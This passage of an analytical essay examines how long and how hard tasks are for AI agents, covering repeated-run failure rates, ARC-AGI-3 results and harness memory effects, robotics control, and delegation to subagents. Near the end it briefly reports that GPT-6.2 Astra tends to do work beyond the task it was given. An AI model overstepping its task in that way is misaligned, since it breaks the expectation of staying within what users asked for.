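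Zhao's solution is to compare repeated runs of the same task. If the failure rate is constant within each task, two runs should be as likely to both succeed as one run of a task twice as long. In the example, the chance that two runs of a four-hour task both succeed is 36%, the same as for one run of an eight-hour task. If the average failure rate falls during a task, the task that a single run is equally likely to complete must be at least twice as long, and if the rate rises, at most twice as long.

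This distinguishes the two one-hour examples. The factor would be two for tasks like the invoices, which have many independent chances to make a mistake, and one for tasks like the payroll fault, which an agent always or never solves. In METR's data, Zhao's median estimates for the leading models give factors of about 1.3 for the original collection of tasks and 1.4 for the newer one. Real tasks therefore seem to lie between the two examples, somewhat closer to the payroll fault.

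Judging by 95% confidence intervals, Zhao found no statistically significant fall in the failure rate for any model. When Zhao compared runs from different batches, the failure rate rose significantly for all five leading models in the original collection, but for only three of the five leading models that could be tested this way in the newer one. When Zhao used all pairs of runs but kept only tasks with measured human times, none of ten models showed a significant rise. The method also assumes that repeated runs are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and METR's data aren't enough to confirm either assumption.

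A rising rate could mean that an agent's errors build on one another during a run, or that longer tasks require harder choices, so that difficulty grows faster than human time. In the second case, time would be a misleading measure even if the agent never got worse during a run. Zhao notes that METR's data can't separate these explanations, because each task has only one length.

### Steps without decisions

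Researchers can avoid using human time as a measure by building a task with a known number of steps. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models the knowledge and the plan for a synthetic task, so the models only had to carry out the steps.

As with chains of skills, small improvements in accuracy have a large effect. If the steps were independent, raising a model's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% would increase the number of steps it has a 50% chance of completing in a row from 69 to 693.

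But the steps weren't independent. According to the summary in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, earlier errors made later ones more likely in models that answered without first writing out their reasoning. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3 was still relatively accurate at the hundredth turn. Errors may therefore compound in long runs, though this is less likely with the reasoning models that now power most agents.

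The experiment also shows that the argument's fourth premise, that difficulty depends on the number of real choices, is ambiguous. These models were given the plan, so they had nothing to decide in the ordinary sense, but the task still got harder as it got longer. Any step the agent might get wrong therefore has to count towards the difficulty, even if no competent person would call it a choice.

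### How much experience does each lesson take?

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on when transformative AI might arrive used "effective horizon length" differently, to mean how much experience a model needs, on average, before one can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost immediately, so its horizon length can be about a second. A model that runs a company and learns only from the annual profit might need a year of experience for each piece of feedback.

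Cotra's horizon length helps determine how much compute training takes, while METR's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a finished agent can do. The two can differ greatly if skills learned from quick feedback carry over to long tasks. In Cotra's model, training compute is proportional to horizon length, so lengthening the horizon from one second to one year multiplies the compute by about 30 million.

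Long tasks no longer seem to require equally long training episodes, at least for software. If every training signal took a 40-hour week of work, a million signals would take about 20,000 working years. Yet models that did most of their early learning one token at a time can now complete some week-long tasks. This doesn't prove that quick feedback is enough, because developers also train agents on whole tasks, some of which may last hours.

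Slow feedback may still be an obstacle elsewhere. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning is hard to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as when choosing a research direction. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Slow feedback in training could explain this weakness, but so could a shortage of examples or unclear standards.

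Cotra later revised the forecast. *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project* quotes Cotra as attributing the changes largely to "thinking about things more", so the revision was not a clean test of the assumption.

### What would a better measure record?

To measure decision depth, researchers would have to examine the individual choices within each run. They could extend the test that Shen and colleagues ran on a web-search agent, and record how much each choice changes the chance of success. In the billing example, suppose the repair succeeds 80% of the time after the agent blames the date helper and 10% of the time after it blames the function that calls the helper. That choice changes the chance of success by 70 percentage points. Opening one file before another might change it by two. These measurements would show whether a task has sixty small risks or one large one.

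The alternative actions to test would have to come from other models and people as well as the agent, because an agent that always misdiagnoses the payroll fault never considers the right answer. The record should also show whether the agent could still recover after a bad choice, and how much work the recovery took.

Testing three alternatives at each of 64 turns, with 20 completions per alternative, would take 3,840 partial runs for a single task. Timing one person takes far less work, and *BRIDGE* (2026), which is unrelated to Laidlaw's dataset of the same name, aims to remove the need for timing by predicting human times from models' results. Such predictions could extend the time-horizon chart to many more tasks, but they would still describe each task with a single number.

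As an easier first step, Zhao suggests giving agents the same task at several lengths and running each version repeatedly. Researchers could also plant errors during the task to see how often an agent recovers. If the success rate fell steadily as routine work was added, small slips would be the likely cause. If it dropped sharply when one part was included, that part would probably contain a decisive choice, even if a person could finish it in a few minutes.

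## Which tasks stay long even for an agent that acts in language?

Language shortens a task when the agent can name a useful stretch of behaviour and has a fair idea of which one to choose next. Some tasks stay long even if every tool and skill works. The important choices may be too fine or too quick to put into words, the agent may not know what its actions do, or an early choice may limit everything that follows. Models improved very quickly at the first two kinds of task in 2026, but their progress on the third is harder to judge.

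### Movements that words describe badly

A glass that slides off a table 75 centimetres high hits the floor in about 0.39 seconds. Aggarwal and Welleck's model needed about 0.4 seconds to write one action for its robot arms, so it couldn't have started to catch the glass before it landed. A larger action wouldn't help, because the agent can't choose it until the glass starts to fall.

Tasks that need precise movement can also stay long. A model can describe any movement exactly by writing out the joint angles, but an arm with seven joints that receives 20 commands a second needs 1,400 numbers for ten seconds of movement. Writing those numbers as text doesn't reduce how many choices the model has to make. "Grip a little tighter" is much shorter, but it doesn't specify how much tighter, which may determine whether an egg breaks.

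Code partly solves this problem. A model can write a short program that tightens a robot's grip until a sensor stops detecting slip. The model decides on the rule once, and the program makes the hundreds of small corrections. This works only if the model knows what to measure and how to respond, which is far easier for gripping an egg than for tying a shoelace.

General-purpose models are still getting better at controlling robots. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's report that robots controlled by Claude Fable 5.2 solved a puzzle cube and unscrewed a bottle cap. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, the model beat other frontier models and most systems built specifically for robots. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 41% on Ember-0, another robotics benchmark, where the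 previous best was 20%. These scores don't show whether the models found better descriptions of the movements or just wrote better numbers. Either way, fine control seems unlikely to be a permanent limit.

### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 games that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs contests in AI reasoning, built to test agents in worlds they know nothing about. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the agent can press up to five keys, undo its last move or click on a cell. The agent is told little more than that it is playing a game and should win, so it has to discover what the actions do and what counts as winning. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, which makes knowledge from text much less useful than in Minecraft.

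The games in this test wait for each action, so speed doesn't matter. The levels are also short. In one game, people need fewer than five actions for the first level and about 50 for the sixth. Getting a diamond pickaxe in Minecraft, by comparison, takes 24,000 key presses. The designers kept a game only if at least two of ten members of the public completed it on their first attempt. Yet the best frontier model scored 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026.

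A task can be very hard for an agent even if it takes few actions. With five keys, there are about 10^35 possible sequences of 50 presses. A person who has noticed that one shape moves and another blocks it can ignore nearly all of them. An agent without that understanding has no good prior over its actions, and there is no predefined set of larger actions to choose from.

The scoring rewards agents that learn quickly. For each completed level, ARC Prize divides a typical successful player's number of actions by the agent's and squares the result, so an agent that takes twice as many actions gets 25%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five scored levels, the first is worth a fifteenth of the total. An agent could therefore score about 0.5% overall by matching people on the first level of one game in 13 and completing nothing else.

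Systematic search was more practical in a 2025 preview of ARC-AGI-3 than in the 2026 version. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that the preview allowed up to 96,000 steps per game. When frontier models take the 2026 version, an attempt ends once the agent has used five times as many actions as a human on a level.

### From 0.5% to 79% in eight months

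Scores on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard setup rose quickly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in late July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. Mowshowitz reports that in November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%.

The models were improving, but the harness, the software that passes observations to the model, keeps its history and sends its actions to the game, also made a large difference. In the official harness that OpenAI examined, the model lost its private reasoning after every action and had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. At one character per cell, that limit holds at most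 42 screens, fewer than the longest levels require.

OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning from turn to turn and summarised the conversation when it grew too long, instead of losing the beginning. On the public games, which are easier than the ones used for official scores, GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3% to 38.3% and wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

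ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports an even larger effect for the next model. In the standard setup, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, while in the other it used OpenAI's own methods for keeping its reasoning and summarising its history.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | OpenAI's memory methods |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
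| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did far better with good memory and no extra reasoning than with maximum reasoning and poor memory. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra later scored 100% in a similar setup. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, presumably also in a comparable setup, since that is well above its standard score.

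### Building a vocabulary during the game

Astra's notes show how a language model can shorten a task that has no ready-made words for its actions. In one game, the model worked out that clicking certain cells rotated or resized coloured mechanisms. It gave each operation a short name, recorded which cell to click for it, and then wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". The model invented these language-level actions for that game, and it couldn't have written them at the start because it first had to learn what the operations were.

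When Astra could also run code, it wrote small programs for each game. ARC Prize describes a maze with guards where the model first wrote a route-finder, then added rules for combat and moving patrols. Another program compared its predictions with what happened. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models work this way from the start. The models wrote each game's rules as a program, tested it against past observations and used it to plan. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 99% on the public games, with the stronger Fable 5 replaying games that went badly.

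The model doesn't have to be large. ARC Prize (2026) gave its first milestone prize to Tufa Labs, whose small open model treated each game as a programming problem. Faisal reports that the same team won the full competition in December with a score of 72.56%. But these entries were specialised for the benchmark, and specialised strategies may not carry over to new games. In an early test described in *ARC-AGI-3*, one hand-built harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another.

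Most of the difficulty seems to lie in understanding the game. With its better memory, Astra took fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize found that frontier models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game, though it had expected AI agents to need much more exploration even when they succeeded. This supports the argument's fourth premise, that difficulty depends on the number of real choices. Most of those choices are about what to try and what to conclude from the result, so they come before the agent has any larger actions to use.

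Many models still can't gather the evidence they need to infer a rule. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles show worked examples of a hidden rule, but only 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3, where the solver must find the rules by exploring. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61.3% and 2.8% on the same two benchmarks, according to ARC Prize. These models are evidently much better at inferring a rule from evidence they are given than at deciding what evidence to collect.

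The games are also tidier than most unfamiliar situations, because the same action in the same state always has the same result and every level has a definite end. An agent that joins a company and has to learn its unwritten rules can't rely on either, and its experiments may annoy people.

### Why was Pokémon easier?

GPT-5.6 Sol finished the role-playing game Pokémon FireRed but scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a contrast that puzzled OpenAI. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* says that Claude Fable 5 also finished FireRed before it could complete every ARC-AGI-3 game. In both cases, the harness gave the model images of the screen, so it had to read the map and menus itself.

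FireRed takes far more button presses than an ARC-AGI-3 level. The player explores a large map, catches and trains creatures, wins eight badges and then faces a final series of battles, which takes most people dozens of hours. But people have been writing guides to the game since 2004, and its characters explain a good deal in plain text, so a model can start with a sensible plan and names for nearly everything in it.

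FireRed is also forgiving. A player who loses a battle loses some money and returns to a place where the team can recover, and a player who picks poor creatures can usually make up for it by spending more time on training. A run may involve thousands of choices, but few of them can ruin it. NetHack, a dungeon game that generates new levels for every attempt, is much harsher because the character's death normally ends the game for good. Players have documented NetHack thoroughly too, so a model may know its rules well, but one careless move can still end its run.

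A game isn't hard for an agent just because it's unfamiliar. GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in the card game Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's training data ended. Each card's effect is written on the card, and the training data probably covered the first game in the series. The model also got through the first stages of Baba Is You, a puzzle game whose rules are written in word blocks on the screen. The games in ARC-AGI-3 have no written rules and don't belong to a familiar genre.

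### Choices that bind later ones

Suppose an agent runs a simulated shop for a year. In July, it signs a contract to buy 200 ice creams a week until the following June. It then sets prices sensibly, answers customers and pays its bills on time, but by January the shop is losing money because of the contract. Larger actions such as "set this week's prices" would reduce the number of decisions between signing the contract and seeing the losses, but they wouldn't make the contract any easier to judge in July.

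Software projects contain many choices of this kind. An agent that builds a billing system might store every due date without a time zone. The program passes its tests, and nobody notices the problem for hundreds of turns, until the first overseas customer is charged a late fee a day early. By then, dozens of files depend on the format. A single command can change all of them, but the agent has to trace the early fee back to the date format and find what else relied on it.

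The choice that most constrains an agent's later work may be how it interprets the request. Mowshowitz finds that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted and tends to do work beyond the task. An agent that misunderstands its goal on the first turn can carry out the next thousand turns perfectly and still deliver something useless. Every tool works, and every test the agent writes for itself may pass.

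### Does the horizon grow back?

One objection is that although larger actions shorten existing tasks, people will respond by setting larger tasks. If each command replaces 100 key presses but projects become 100 times as long, an agent makes as many decisions per project as before. There are signs of this. Anthropic's *Claude Fable* promotes Fable 5 for days-long tasks that earlier models couldn't sustain, and Mowshowitz recommends its successor mainly for difficult, complex or long tasks because cheaper models already handle ordinary ones.

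The reply is that agents can apply abstraction again by dividing long tasks among subagents. Suppose a project takes 10,000 turns. A lead agent divides it into ten parts and gives each to a subagent, which is another copy of the model with its own instructions and history. The subagents divide their parts in the same way, until the lowest plans cover ten turns each. No agent has to think about more than ten steps, however long the project is.

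Delegation shortens each agent's horizon, but the project still contains 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 plans. If each plan has a 99% chance of being sound, and one bad plan ruins the project, the project succeeds about once in 70,000 attempts. If tests catch and repair every bad plan in the bottom two levels, only the top 11 plans can ruin the project, and its chance of success rises to about 90%.

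Notes and summaries have a similar weakness, because an agent must decide what to keep before it knows what it will need. Astra scored much lower on ARC-AGI-3 with only its own notes than in OpenAI's setup, which shows how much this can matter. But the summaries in OpenAI's setup also left things out, so compressing the past can work. Astra may have done worse in the standard setup partly because OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning.

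The longest successful runs in 2026 mostly involved work that software can check. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, writing it in a form that a computer can verify line by line. A faulty step in such a proof fails immediately, so the agent can't build on it for long. The model also helped engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. In a migration, the new program's behaviour can be compared with the old one's. Anthropic says Fable 5 could already work for days by planning in stages, delegating to subagents and checking its own work. These reports are good evidence that abstraction can be repeated over very long runs, but they describe successes and give no failure rate.

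Results are weaker where a person has to judge the finished work. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 produced acceptable work 41.3% of the time on the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects. That is about twice the rate of Claude Opus 5.5. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the standard expected of an employee. Neither test isolates the effect of length, since a model can also fail a short task by misjudging what a good result looks like. Still, the pattern is what the calculation with 1,111 plans would predict. Agents can now complete very long projects when something catches their mistakes early, but they are much less dependable when the first real check comes at the end.
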